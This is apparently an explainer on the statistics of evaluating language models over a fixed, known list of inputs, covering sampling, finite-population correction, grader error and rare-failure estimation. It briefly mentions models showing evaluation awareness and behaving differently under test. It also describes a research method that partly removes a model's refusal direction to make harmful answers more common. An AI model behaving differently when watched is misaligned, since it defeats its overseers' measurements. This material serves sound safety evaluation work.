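# Evaluating a model on a fixed, non-random list of known deployment inputs

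## What changes when the inputs are known in advance

Evaluating a language model means running it on a set of inputs and counting how often its outputs show some behaviour, such as a false statement or a breach of policy. Most evaluations use the results to predict how the model will behave on inputs that users haven't written yet. Sometimes, though, the deployment inputs already exist, as when a company has an archive to summarise or a fixed set of prompts that it runs every night. The company then needs to know how the model behaves on those inputs, which is a narrower question than how it behaves in general.

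Take a firm with a backlog of N = 10,000 letters from customers, all of which it wants a model to answer. The letters are on disk and no more will join the pile. Write y_i = 1 if the model's answer to letter i is faulty, and y_i = 0 if it is not. Somebody has to decide which, and that person (or, often, another model) is the *grader*. The 10,000 letters are the *list*: the specified, finite set of inputs on which the firm wants to know the model's behaviour. The share of faulty answers is the *list rate*:

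θ = (y_1 + y_2 + … + y_N) / N

With 200 faulty answers, θ is 2%. A language model can answer the same letter differently on different runs, so y_i may be 1 on one run and 0 on another. In that case p_i, the probability that an answer to letter i is faulty, replaces y_i, and the list rate is the average of the p_i. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model always choose its most likely next word, does not reliably remove this variation. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, cite earlier work that found differences between runs even at that setting.

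### Three questions about the same letters

The firm could be asking any of these:

- How many of the 10,000 answers will be faulty? (the list rate)
- Is the answer to this particular letter faulty? (a verdict on each input)
- How often will the model fail on letters that are not on the list, such as next month's? (the rate outside the list)

The three questions can have very different answers, though it is easy to quote one test result as if it answered them all. Suppose 9,000 of the letters ask for something simple, like a change of address, and the model gets 1% of them wrong. The other 1,000 are complaints about money, and it gets 11% of those wrong. That makes 90 + 110 = 200 faulty answers, a list rate of 2%.

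Knowing that 2% of the answers are faulty does not show which ones are. Suppose the firm also has an *outcome predictor*, a model that takes little compute and predicts whether the tested model will fail on an input without running it. A predictor that labels every answer as fine is right about 9,800 of the 10,000 letters, but it catches none of the 200 faulty answers. Another predictor flags 200 letters, of which 100 get faulty answers. This gives exactly the right list rate, yet 100 faulty answers go out to customers while staff reread 100 good ones. A method can therefore get the rate right and still be poor at identifying the faulty answers, although correct verdicts on all the letters always add up to the correct rate.

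If next month's post also contains 10,000 letters, but 3,000 of them are complaints, the model fails on 1% of 7,000 and 11% of 3,000, which is 400 letters, or 4%. The model handles each kind of letter as well as before. But the *production rate*, meaning how often a behaviour turns up in real use after release, is double the 2% that a flawless count on the backlog would have led the firm to expect. The *multiplicative error* measures the size of such a miss as the larger of forecast/actual and actual/forecast. Here it is 2x, and it would also be 2x if the actual rate had been 1%.

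### Vapnik's advice

Learning theory distinguishes inference about all cases from inference about given cases. *Inductive* inference goes from observed cases to a general rule, then applies the rule to new cases. *Transductive* inference goes directly to the specified cases. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (2013), in *Learning by Transduction*, describe it as "inference from particular to particular". If the firm has graded 500 answers, an inductive evaluator would use them to work out which kinds of letter the model fails on, in a form that covers any letter anyone might send. A transductive evaluator would use them only to infer the 9,500 missing values of y_i.

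Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, stated this as a maxim in *Noninductive Methods of Inference* (2006) for anyone solving a problem of interest: "do not solve a more general problem as an intermediate ...". He concludes, among other things, that someone who needs a function's values only at given points should not estimate the whole function. Chapelle, Vapnik and Weston explain why in *Transductive Inference for Estimating Values of Functions*. Estimating a function means estimating its value everywhere it is defined, usually at infinitely many points, so someone who does this is trying to estimate more from limited data than the task requires.

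The evidence for this advice is mixed. Vapnik, its chief advocate, reports a contest in predicting the bioactivity of molecules, with 1,909 labelled examples and 634 to classify. His support vector method (a standard technique for drawing a boundary between two classes) classified 74.5% of the 634 correctly in its inductive form and 82.3% in its transductive form. But when Gammerman and colleagues, including Vapnik, separated handwritten 2s from 7s, their transductive algorithm made 5 errors in 100 and the ordinary inductive one made 1. They had designed theirs to maximise its stated confidence in each prediction, which reduced its accuracy. Derbeko, El-Yaniv and Meir (2011), in *Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms*, add that transduction looks like the easier task but that few algorithms for it had come with useful proofs. The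 advice seems sound as a guide to what to aim at, but a method built on it is not guaranteed to beat one that ignores it.

An evaluator is also better off than the learners in these experiments, who could not look up the missing labels. The firm can observe y_4012 directly by running the model on letter 4,012 and having the grader read the answer. It needs to infer results only for letters it decides not to run, usually to save money. The maxim still allows the firm to use a general rule as a tool, such as an outcome predictor trained on 500 graded answers, so long as the firm judges the predictor by its results on these 10,000 letters.

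Vapnik also describes a "transductive selection" problem, in which the task is to find the k members of a given set most likely to belong to some class, without classifying the rest. A firm with enough staff to reread 300 answers needs to find only the 300 most suspect letters. It can leave the borderline ones, which are the hardest to classify, undecided. He also warns against estimating predictive values when the goal is to act well. If the firm will use the model whenever the list rate is below 5%, it does not need to know whether the rate is 1.8% or 2.1%.

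### Why a non-random list does no harm here

"Non-random" means that the inputs were not selected by a chance process with known probabilities. The customers wrote for their own reasons, and an engineer may have picked each prompt on a test list because it had caused trouble before. This will worry anyone trained in survey statistics, because the usual error formulas assume a random draw.

As long as the list itself is the target, its non-random selection is not a problem, because θ is an average over 10,000 particular letters and is the same however they were chosen. Suppose the firm gives the model only its 10,000 hardest letters and keeps the easy ones for staff. Those letters are very unrepresentative of the firm's post, but their list rate is still what the firm should want to know, because they are the letters the model will answer.

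*Finite-population inference* fits this situation because it estimates a quantity of a fixed, finite set, and chance enters only through which members someone examines. Wu and colleagues treat benchmarks this way, taking the questions as given rather than assuming they are independent draws from a *superpopulation*, an imagined larger source. They do so because the people who compile benchmarks often include adversarial and edge cases, so the questions need not resemble what users ask. The 95% in their intervals refers to repeated selections of questions from the same fixed bank. Formal transductive learning uses the same setup, as in *Transductive Rademacher Complexity and its Applications* (El-Yaniv and Pechyony, 2014), where the points are fixed and only the choice of which ones to label is random.

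Choosing inputs haphazardly *within* the list does cause trouble. If the firm runs 100 complaints and 100 simple letters because that feels balanced, it should expect about 11 faults among the complaints and 1 among the simple letters, for a rate of 6%. That is three times the list rate, and it describes an even mix of letters that doesn't exist anywhere. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of how to label grievances in multilingual text, says that a score pooled over an arbitrary mixture "estimates no well-defined quantity".

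The firm can solve this by sampling at random within each kind of letter and keeping track of each letter's *inclusion probability*, the chance, set by the evaluator, that a given input on the list is among those run. Here it would be 100 in 1,000 for a complaint and 100 in 9,000 for a simple letter. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes gives 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%. Without these probabilities, the firm faces selection bias and has to rely on assumptions instead. As an easy further precaution, the grievance study fixes and versions its set of eligible sentences before any scoring starts. If a firm drops unreadable letters halfway through its test without saying so, it changes the list and therefore what the list rate measures.

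### A list that is the deployment, and a list that stands in for it

Everything so far depends on how the firm will use the result. In some cases, the list contains every input the model will handle in deployment. With the backlog, the model answers these 10,000 letters and then the job is over. Similarly, a shop might have a model write descriptions for the 3,000 products in its catalogue once, for publication.

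In other cases the list stands in for inputs that do not exist yet. The firm might use last month's letters to decide whether the model should answer next month's, or a developer might replay recorded conversations through an unreleased model. OpenAI calls this second practice *deployment simulation* in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The new model receives a *prefix*, a recorded conversation up to and including a user's message, and writes the next reply.

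The statistician W. Edwards Deming drew this distinction in *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975). He calls a study *enumerative* if it estimates how many units in a given collection belong to some class, and *analytic* if it is to guide action on the process that will produce future units. Working out a fair price for an inventory is enumerative, since the buyer gets only that stock. Testing varieties of wheat is analytic, since the purpose is to decide what to plant in future.

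The same list can serve both purposes, so inspecting it doesn't show which case applies. Deming and Stephan (1941), in *On the interpretation of censuses as samples*, argue that a census has to cover everybody when it is used to count the people alive on a certain date, but is only a sample when it is used as a basis for decisions about the future. Deming (1941) makes much the same point about factories. Testing all of last month's production still tests only a sample of what those machines would turn out if they ran again under the same conditions. Likewise, a benchmark's list rate is the final answer for a leaderboard that ranks models on those questions, but only a proxy for a hospital that wants to know how a model will handle its patients' questions.

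The arithmetic shows what the second use adds. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, split the error of an estimate into two parts:

estimate − superpopulation rate = (estimate − list rate) + (list rate − superpopulation rate)

The difference between the estimate and the list rate comes from inputs that were not run, so it disappears once the firm has run and correctly graded all 10,000 letters. The difference between the list rate and the superpopulation rate remains. If the letters were independent draws from a stable source with a 2% failure rate, this remaining difference would have a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points. The distinction also matters for planning a test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) compares predictions of an evaluation's precision with real results and finds that predictions which ignore the finite size of the question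 pool are off by 13–35%.

But 0.14 points is small next to the jump from 2% to 4% that a few more complaints produced above. The formula assumes that next month's letters come from the same source as this month's, and in the example they did not. Deming thought that statistics could not solve this problem. In the abstract of his 1975 article, which the Deming Institute reproduces, he holds that an enumerative study can reduce its sampling error to any desired level, but that it is impossible to compute the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic problem. For language models he seems right, at least about computing that risk from the list alone. OpenAI expects any release to change what people type, especially if users adapt to what the new model can do. A developer can still compare old forecasts with the production rates that followed, which gives it a useful track record but not an error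 bar.

### Five sources of error

An estimate can go wrong in five ways:

- **Inputs not run:** the firm grades 500 answers, and the other 9,500 may contain more faults or fewer.
- **Randomness of outputs:** the model answers letter 17 well in the test and badly when the answer goes to the customer.
- **Grader mistakes:** a grader that catches every real fault but also rejects 1% of the good answers turns a list rate of 2% into an apparent 3%.
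- **Test conditions unlike use:** the model lacks a tool that it will have in service, or it shows *evaluation awareness*, the ability to recognise a test as a test (or reasoning that it is in one), and behaves differently because of it.
- **A list unlike the deployment:** next month's letters differ from the ones on the list, in kind or in proportion.

For the backlog, the firm can remove nearly all of these errors. If it runs every letter and sends the same answers the grader read, only grader mistakes remain. If it grades one batch of answers and later generates a fresh batch to send, the number of faults may change, depending on how failures are spread across the letters. If every letter has a 2% chance of failing, the fresh batch will typically have within about 14 of 200 faults, but if the same 200 letters always fail and the rest never do, it will have exactly 200 again. When the firm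 uses the letters to predict results on next month's letters, running all of them removes only the error from inputs not run, and the firm has to deal with the other four errors separately.

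## Running the model on every input

The simplest way to learn a list rate is *exhaustive evaluation*, which means running the model on all N inputs and grading all N outputs. If the firm with the 10,000 letters sends the same answers it graded, there is no sampling error, and staff can rewrite the faulty answers before they go out. If the model writes the replacements instead, somebody has to grade those too.

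### When the model will answer again

Often the evaluator discards the test outputs, and the model generates new ones in deployment, as when a company runs the same prompts every night. The list rate is then the mean of the failure probabilities p_i. The evaluator can't observe these probabilities directly, only whether individual answers are faulty.

Suppose the evaluator runs each input k times and divides the number of faulty answers by Nk. One answer to input i contributes a variance of p_i(1 − p_i), which is zero for an input that always fails or never does, and largest at p_i = 0.5. If the runs are independent, these variances add up to k Σ p_i(1 − p_i) for the whole count. Dividing the count by Nk divides its variance by N²k², so

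Var(estimated list rate) = (1/(N²k)) Σ p_i(1 − p_i)

Suppose the model never fails on 9,900 of the letters and fails half the time on the other 100. One pass produces 50 faults on average, a list rate of 0.5%. Only the 100 unreliable letters add variance, 0.25 each. The total variance is therefore 25, and the standard deviation is 5 faults. The usual binomial formula, √(Nθ(1 − θ)), gives about 7.

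The binomial formula would be right if every letter had the same 0.5% chance of failing. In general,

θ(1 − θ) = (average of p_i(1 − p_i)) + (variance of the p_i across the list)

and multiplying by 10,000 gives 49.75 = 25 + 24.75 for these letters. The second term measures how much the letters differ from one another, which can't cause any error in a test that runs all of them. Since that term is never negative, the binomial formula can overstate the error on a fixed list but not understate it. A firm that has made only one pass can use it as a cautious figure.

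Calculating the smaller figure requires at least two passes, because a single verdict doesn't show whether a letter is unreliable. Two answers to the same letter get different verdicts with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i), so half the number of letters with conflicting verdicts estimates the variance of a one-pass count. Here about 50 letters would have conflicting verdicts, giving an estimated variance of about 25.

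More passes improve the estimate of the list rate, but they don't reduce the variation in the next batch of answers. After 100 passes, the estimated number of faults per batch has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the number in the batch that customers receive still varies around 50 with a standard deviation of 5. These figures also depend on the runs being independent. If the model's provider changes something on its servers on Tuesday, ten passes made on Monday won't reflect the change.

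### The superpopulation error bar

The variation between letters matters again once the list stands in for other inputs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supposes that a benchmark's n questions came at random from an infinite, unseen superpopulation, whose mean score is the target. The score on a question is then s = x + ε, where x is the model's average score on that question and ε is the noise of one run, with variance σ². The variance of the estimated mean is

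(Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

For scores of 0 or 1, this gives the binomial standard error √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n), where s̄ is the observed mean. The formula is correct in this setting.

Repeating each question K times divides E[σ²] by K but does not change Var(x). With 100 runs per letter, the run-to-run part of the variance falls from 25 to 0.25, but the part due to the choice of letters stays at 24.75. If the firm uses the estimate to forecast results for other letters from the same source, the standard deviation cannot fall below about 5 faults per 10,000, however often it repeats the test. Miller gives an example where question difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one run, two runs cut the variance by a third, six cut it by five ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. If the same questions were the whole deployment, two runs would halve the variance and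 further runs would bring it towards zero.

Miller advises choosing K large enough that run-to-run noise is small compared with the variation between questions. This suits a list that stands in for a larger set of questions. When the list is the deployment, the firm should instead choose K by how much error it can tolerate, because the variation between questions doesn't show how many runs are enough.

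The two cases also differ when inputs are related. Miller recommends a wider error bar when questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, because a group carries less information about the superpopulation than the same number of unrelated questions. On the reading test DROP, the adjusted standard error was about three times the naive one. A firm that wants to forecast next month's post should make this adjustment if a few customers wrote many of the letters. An estimate of the backlog's list rate doesn't need the adjustment, provided the runs are independent.

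Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the noise unless the model will run at that temperature in use, because doing so changes the quantity being estimated. In one of Miller's examples, the model answers true/false questions with a single token (a word or piece of a word), and its chance of being right ranges evenly from one third to 1. The average score is 2/3 at normal temperature and 3/4 at zero, because at zero the model always gives whichever answer was more likely at normal temperature. For the same reason, a prompt that goes wrong 40% of the time in use could show no failures when tested at temperature zero. If the verdict depends on only one token, a better option is to read that token's probability from the model, which gives p_i without run-to-run noise.

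### How many prompts will fail eventually

The company with nightly prompts may want to know how many of them will fail at least once over the next 1,000 nights. That depends heavily on small values of p_i, which a few runs estimate poorly. A prompt that fails once in 500 runs on average will probably pass all 16 runs of a test, but it has an 86% chance of failing at least once in 1,000.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, analyse the mirror image of this problem: the chance that a model solves a task at least once in k attempts. They treat the tasks as random draws and pool the success counts. With n attempts per task, the counts determine the average chance for any k up to n. For larger k, the counts generally leave a range of possible averages, and narrowing it to a single value takes more attempts per task, even if the number of tasks is unlimited.

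They measured the size of that range on public data with 10,000 attempts per task, as if only 16 were available. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the average probability of failing all of 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600. Forecasters usually get a single estimate by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of difficulty. Singh and Singh don't object to this, but they want the assumption reported with the forecast. The problem is less fundamental on a fixed list with labelled inputs, because each prompt's counts are evidence about its own p_i, though 16 runs still give a very poor estimate of a small p_i.

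### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose the model answers one letter k times without a fault. If its fault probability p_i were 3/k, this would happen about 5% of the time, since (1 − 3/k)^k is close to e^(−3). The 95% upper confidence limit on p_i is therefore about 3/k. For ten runs, the exact limit is 26%. Singh and Singh give an example of how an estimate can depend on the treatment of outcomes that were never observed. On one coding benchmark, 87 of 140 tasks had no success in 10,000 attempts. Treating those tasks as impossible puts the average chance of failing all 1,000 of 1,000 attempts at 71.3%, while a standard small allowance for unseen successes lowers it to 67.8%.

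If none of the N letters shows a fault in any of its k runs, the upper limit on the list rate θ is much lower, about 3/(Nk). This limit holds even when fault rates differ between letters, because the probability of seeing no faults is at most e^(−Nkθ), which drops below 5% once Nkθ exceeds 3. For 10,000 letters with ten runs each, the limit is 0.003%, or 0.3 expected faults per pass through the list.

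But those 0.3 faults could nearly all come from a single letter that fails a quarter of the time. This concentration matters little if the firm will answer the pile only once, since it will probably send no faulty answers. It matters a great deal if users can submit the same input repeatedly. Someone who finds an input with a 20% failure probability has a 93% chance of getting a failure within twelve tries.

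Clean records are even weaker evidence when other letters on the list did fail. If 1,000 letters each fail on 30% of runs, about 28 of them will get through ten runs without a fault, and the firm would be wrong to treat those as safe. Lowering the upper limit on each letter's failure rate to 1 in 10,000 by repetition alone would take 30,000 runs per letter, or 300 million for the list.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

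Researchers have used a statistical technique called *importance sampling* to reduce this computation. The evaluator samples from a source in which the rare event is common, then weights each observation to correct for the change of source.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a small model (one to four layers) would output a particular token after a random string of tokens. The models ran at temperature zero, so only the input was random. The true probabilities, which they found by running about 4.3 billion inputs, lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method had 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to see most of these events even once. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that favoured the target token, did best. *Activation extrapolation*, which fits a distribution to the model's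 internal values and estimates the rare event from its tail, did worse but still beat plain sampling. A firm with a fixed backlog doesn't need to search for inputs because it already has them, but the approach is relevant when a list stands in for a larger source that someone can specify exactly.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turned to the failure probability of each query. From these probabilities they calculate what they call the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once:

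1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_N)

If 10,000 letters each have a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. For a known list, the evaluator can calculate this chance directly from the individual probabilities. Jones and colleagues wanted to forecast the risk for many more queries than they had tested. They converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries, and extended the line. From tests on 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries and came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Such forecasts are useful as a rough warning, but they assume that the later queries come from the same source as the test queries.

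Their main difficulty was measuring p_i. Repeated sampling took so much computation that most of their experiments on misuse used a proxy, such as the probability of one particular harmful sentence. They suggested importance sampling as a remedy, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) developed that idea in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first measured the risk directly, giving five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark 10,000 times each, without trying to trick the models. The table compares the share of requests that got a harmful answer when the model answered once, always choosing its most likely next token, with the share that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples.

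| Model | One answer | At least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Their cheaper method estimates p_i for each request as follows:

1. Make an unsafe version of the model. The researchers compare the model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, which gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction while the model runs makes harmful answers more common.
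2. Keep the unsafe version close to the original, either by blending the two models' probabilities at each token or by letting the unsafe version write only the first few tokens.
3. Choose the strength of these adjustments on a tenth of the requests, looking for the setting that should make the estimates least variable. The same setting then serves for the whole list.
4. Sample answers to each request from the unsafe version and grade them.
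5. Multiply each harmful answer by its weight, (probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version), and divide the total by the number of answers sampled.

Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and each of these answers is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. About 100 of 500 samples from the unsafe version will then be harmful, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The estimated rate of harmful answers for the original model is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Running the original model 500 times would most likely have produced no harmful answers.

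Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to innocent questions, where it gained most when the behaviour was rarest. These results seem solid for probabilities around 1 in 1,000, but the evidence is thinner below that. Even at 1 in 1,000, the brute-force figures are noisy, since 10 harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison also leaves out requests for which brute force found no harmful answers. Some of the estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which 10,000 ordinary runs can't check.

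The method also requires the model's weights, so a firm that rents a model over the internet can't use it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) offer a method that needs only prompts and responses, which they used on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But it estimates how often severe behaviour occurs on artificial prompts built from another model's vocabulary. They warn against treating the results as deployment rates, and the results don't give p_i for the letters on a firm's list.

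A good estimate of p_i may not hold for a rewording of the same input. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests and found that harm probabilities could change by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the probability rose from about 1 in a million to 19% under the worst paraphrase. This doesn't affect a backlog whose wording is fixed, but it means that one recorded wording may poorly represent the similar requests other people will make.

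They did have some success using 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst failure probability among the other 70%. However, they split the paraphrases at random, so rewordings of the same request could end up in both groups, which makes this an easier test than predicting failures on new requests from users.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

All these methods count the answers that the grader flags, and grader errors matter most when failures are rare. In the brute-force experiment, a grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, independently each time, would make about 63% of requests appear to have produced at least one harmful answer. Real grader errors probably cluster on particular kinds of answer, and Angell and colleagues don't report an error rate. They list grader errors as a limitation, which is a reason for caution about the right-hand column of the table.

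The effect on a list rate is easy to work out. Let f be the false-positive rate, the share of good answers that the grader flags, and let g be the false-negative rate, the share of faulty answers that it misses. The measured rate m is then

m = θ(1 − g) + (1 − θ)f

and solving for the true rate gives

θ = (m − f) / (1 − f − g)

If 10 of 10,000 answers are faulty, the true rate is 0.1%. Suppose the grader catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 good answers, or about 100. It then flags about 109 answers, for a measured rate of 1.09%, almost eleven times the true rate. Running the model 100 times on each input would only make the estimate of that 1.09% more precise.

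With the exact error rates, the formula gives the correct answer: (0.01089 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01 − 0.1) = 0.001. But the firm has to know f very accurately. If it believes f is 0.9%, the corrected rate is 0.21%, twice the true rate, and if it believes f is 1.1%, the corrected rate is negative. Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 points requires checking about 9,900 good answers by hand, nearly the whole list. The firm also has to measure the grader's error rates on answers like these, because rates measured on other material, or for a grader with different information, such as one that also reads the model's reasoning, may not apply.

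High agreement with human graders doesn't prevent this error, since the grader in this example gives the right verdict on 99% of the answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a related problem in comparisons between systems. Statistical tests on raw scores from a model grader showed differences that weren't there, and for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo recommends having people label part of the data, using those labels to estimate the grader's bias, and correcting the overall result. The accompanying software requires at least 15 human labels, which would be far too few here because 15 randomly chosen answers have an 86% chance of containing none of this grader's false alarms.

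When failures are rare, it is usually better for staff to read every flagged answer than to rely on the formula. Here they would read 109 answers and find the 9 real faults, removing all the false positives. Missed faults are harder to deal with. If staff also read 1,000 randomly chosen answers from the 9,891 that the grader passed and find nothing wrong, there could still be about 30 faults among the 9,891, three times as many as the whole list contains.

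## Running the model on a random part of the list

If running or grading all 10,000 letters costs too much, the firm can run some of them and estimate the list rate from the results. This works even if the list isn't random, as long as the firm chooses at random which letters to run. Statisticians call this *design-based inference*, because the probabilities come from the evaluator's sampling design and not from a theory of how the letters arose. If a computer picks 1,000 of the 10,000 letters with equal chances, each faulty letter has a 1 in 10 chance of being picked, whoever wrote it and whatever it is about.

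The evaluator must not be able to influence the draw, or repeat it until the sample looks good. Election officials have a procedure for this, because they audit vote counts by sampling ballots. In Pennsylvania, counties first uploaded spreadsheets of their stored ballots, then staff rolled dice on a livestream to produce a 20-digit number, which software used to pick the batches, according to the Department of State's *November 5, 2024, Risk-Limiting Audit Report*. Georgia added a further safeguard in June 2026, according to The Citizen's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026). An official posted a hash of the machine tallies (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) so that the public could check that the tallies stayed the same after the audit began. A firm can easily do the same with its list of letters, by fixing the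 list before rolling the dice and posting a hash of it.

### Simple random samples

In a *simple random sample without replacement*, every set of n letters is equally likely and no letter comes up twice. The share r of faulty answers in the sample estimates the list rate, with a standard error of about

√(r(1 − r)/n) × √(1 − n/N)

The factor √(1 − n/N) is the *finite-population correction*. It shrinks to zero as the sample grows to cover the whole list, because there are fewer unseen letters to be wrong about.

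Suppose the firm runs 1,000 letters and finds 20 faults. The estimate is 2%, or 200 faulty letters in the whole list. The first factor is 0.44 percentage points and the correction is √0.9, or 0.95, so the standard error is about 0.42 points. Now suppose it runs 5,000 letters and finds 100 faults. The first factor is 0.20 points and the correction is √0.5, or 0.71, so the standard error is about 0.14 points.

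The correction matters little when the sample is a small part of the list. With 1,000 letters from a pile of 10 million, the standard error would be 0.44 points instead of 0.42, so precision depends almost entirely on the number of letters run. The gain is large when the sample is half the list. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) cites a result by Serfling that replaces n with n/(1 − (n − 1)/N) in a standard bound on the error. With 5,000 letters out of 10,000, that bound is about as tight as it would be for 10,000 independent draws.

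The firm shouldn't apply the full correction in two situations. One is when the model will answer the letters again. Sampling without replacement reduces the error from differences between letters, but not the run-to-run noise in the answers. In the earlier list, 100 letters fail half the time and the rest never fail. One run on each of 5,000 letters gives a standard error of 0.086 points for the long-run list rate, while the formula above would give 0.071.

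The other case is when the letters stand in for next month's. The firm should then leave out the correction, because next month's letters are not in the pile. Running 5,000 letters gives a standard error of 0.20 points, compared with the 0.14 given earlier for running all 10,000. Both figures assume that the source of the letters doesn't change.

### When the sample contains no faults

If none of the 1,000 letters produces a fault, r is 0 and the formula gives a standard error of 0, which is absurd. The firm can use the *hypergeometric distribution* instead, which gives the exact probability of each possible count in a simple random sample. If M of the N letters are faulty, the probability of finding x of them is

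C(M, x) × C(N − M, n − x) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For x = 0 and n = 1,000 this becomes a product of M factors, (9,000/10,000) × (8,999/9,999) × …, or roughly 0.9^M. With 28 faulty letters on the list, a clean sample has a probability of 5.2%. With 29 it has a probability of 4.7%. A clean sample of 1,000 therefore leaves up to 28 faulty letters at 95% confidence. For a clean sample of 5,000, the probability roughly halves with each further faulty letter, from 6.2% with four to 3.1% with five, so up to 4 remain possible.

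The *rule of three*, which sets the upper limit on the fault rate at 3/n, gives limits of 30 and 6 faulty letters for the same samples. It assumes independent draws from an endless source, so its limit is too high for the backlog, and the error grows with the share of the list the firm has run. The rule is right when the firm uses the list to estimate the fault rate in future letters, provided they come from the same source. After 5,000 answers with no faults, the upper limit would be 4 faulty letters in the backlog but about 6 per 10,000 in future letters.

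Ruling out even one faulty letter takes far more work. A random sample of n letters from a list of N misses a single faulty one with probability 1 − n/N, so the firm would need a clean sample of 9,500 to rule it out at 95% confidence. If one bad answer would be a disaster, sampling takes almost as much work as running the whole list.

The same distribution gives exact intervals when there are some faults. For each possible M, the evaluator finds a range of sample counts with at least 95% probability, then keeps every M whose range includes the observed count. For 20 faults in a sample of 1,000 letters, with up to 2.5% left over at each end, this gives about 125 to 300 faulty letters in the full list. The standard error gives 118 to 282, which is too low at both ends because it doesn't account for the lopsided distribution of small counts. Bartroff, Lorden and Wang (2021), in *Optimal and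 fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*, choose the shortest possible range for each M and then adjust the ranges so that there are no gaps between the values of M that are kept. Their intervals have the smallest average size possible for an exact method, and free software computes them.

### Running some letters with higher probability

Giving every input an equal chance of being drawn is often wasteful. In the backlog, the 1,000 complaints have an 11% fault rate and account for more than half of the 200 faults, yet a simple random sample of 1,000 letters contains only about 100 complaints. *Stratified sampling*, used in the earlier example, draws at random within each kind of letter and weights the results by each kind's real size.

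Stratifying alone barely improves precision. If the firm runs 900 simple letters and 100 complaints, matching their shares of the list, the standard error falls only from 0.42 to 0.41 points. The estimate is more precise if the number run from each group is proportional to the group's size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's fault rate. With about 740 simple letters and 260 complaints, the standard error is 0.36 points. A simple random sample would need about 1,330 letters to match that. The firm has to guess the fault rates beforehand, but a poor guess only makes the estimate less precise and doesn't bias it.

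The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* extends this weighting to any set of inclusion probabilities. If π_i is the probability that letter i is among those run, then

estimated list rate = (1/N) × (sum of y_i/π_i over the letters run)

A letter with a 5% chance of selection appears in one sample out of 20 on average, and counts as 20 letters when it does. Its contribution averages y_i over repeated samples, so the estimate is unbiased as long as every letter has a nonzero chance of selection.

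Suppose a keyword search marks 500 letters as suspicious. The firm runs 400 of them at random (π = 0.8) and 475 of the other 9,500 (π = 0.05). It finds 96 faults among the suspicious letters and 4 among the rest. The raw share is 100 faults in 875 letters, or 11.4%, which describes nothing but the sample. With the weights, the estimated number of faulty letters is

96/0.8 + 4/0.05 = 120 + 80 = 200

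which is a list rate of 2%. The standard error is about 0.39 points, nearly all of it from the unsuspicious letters, where one fault more or less moves the estimate by 20. With 175 suspicious letters and 700 others, the same number of runs would have brought the standard error down to 0.34 points, but the firm would have found about 48 faults instead of 100. The best sample for estimating a rate is usually not the best one for catching bad answers before they go out.

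An outcome predictor could also supply the suspicion scores, and its predictions can further reduce the number of runs. Auditors of company accounts face a related problem, because an error in a large payment matters more than an error in a small one. Shekhar and colleagues weight each transaction by its share of the total value and select valuable ones more often. To be completely certain, an auditor would have to check transactions from the largest down until the remainder was too small to matter. Accepting, say, a 1% risk of error lets the auditor sample at random and stop much earlier.

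Large weights make the usual error formulas less reliable. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) explains that errors in financial and election audits are typically zero or small but occasionally large, which can make approximations based on a standard distribution very inaccurate. In the example, if the 475 unsuspicious letters had all been fine, the formula would have given that group a margin of error of zero, although up to 58 of the 9,500 could still be faulty at 95% confidence. The guarantees for more elaborate schemes are also often only approximate. Wu and colleagues prove that their intervals, which use adaptive selection probabilities, are valid as samples grow large. They also tried a simple bound that holds at any sample size, but with 1,200 questions it gave a margin of plus or minus 1.57 for an accuracy that must lie between 0 and 1.

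### When the weights fail

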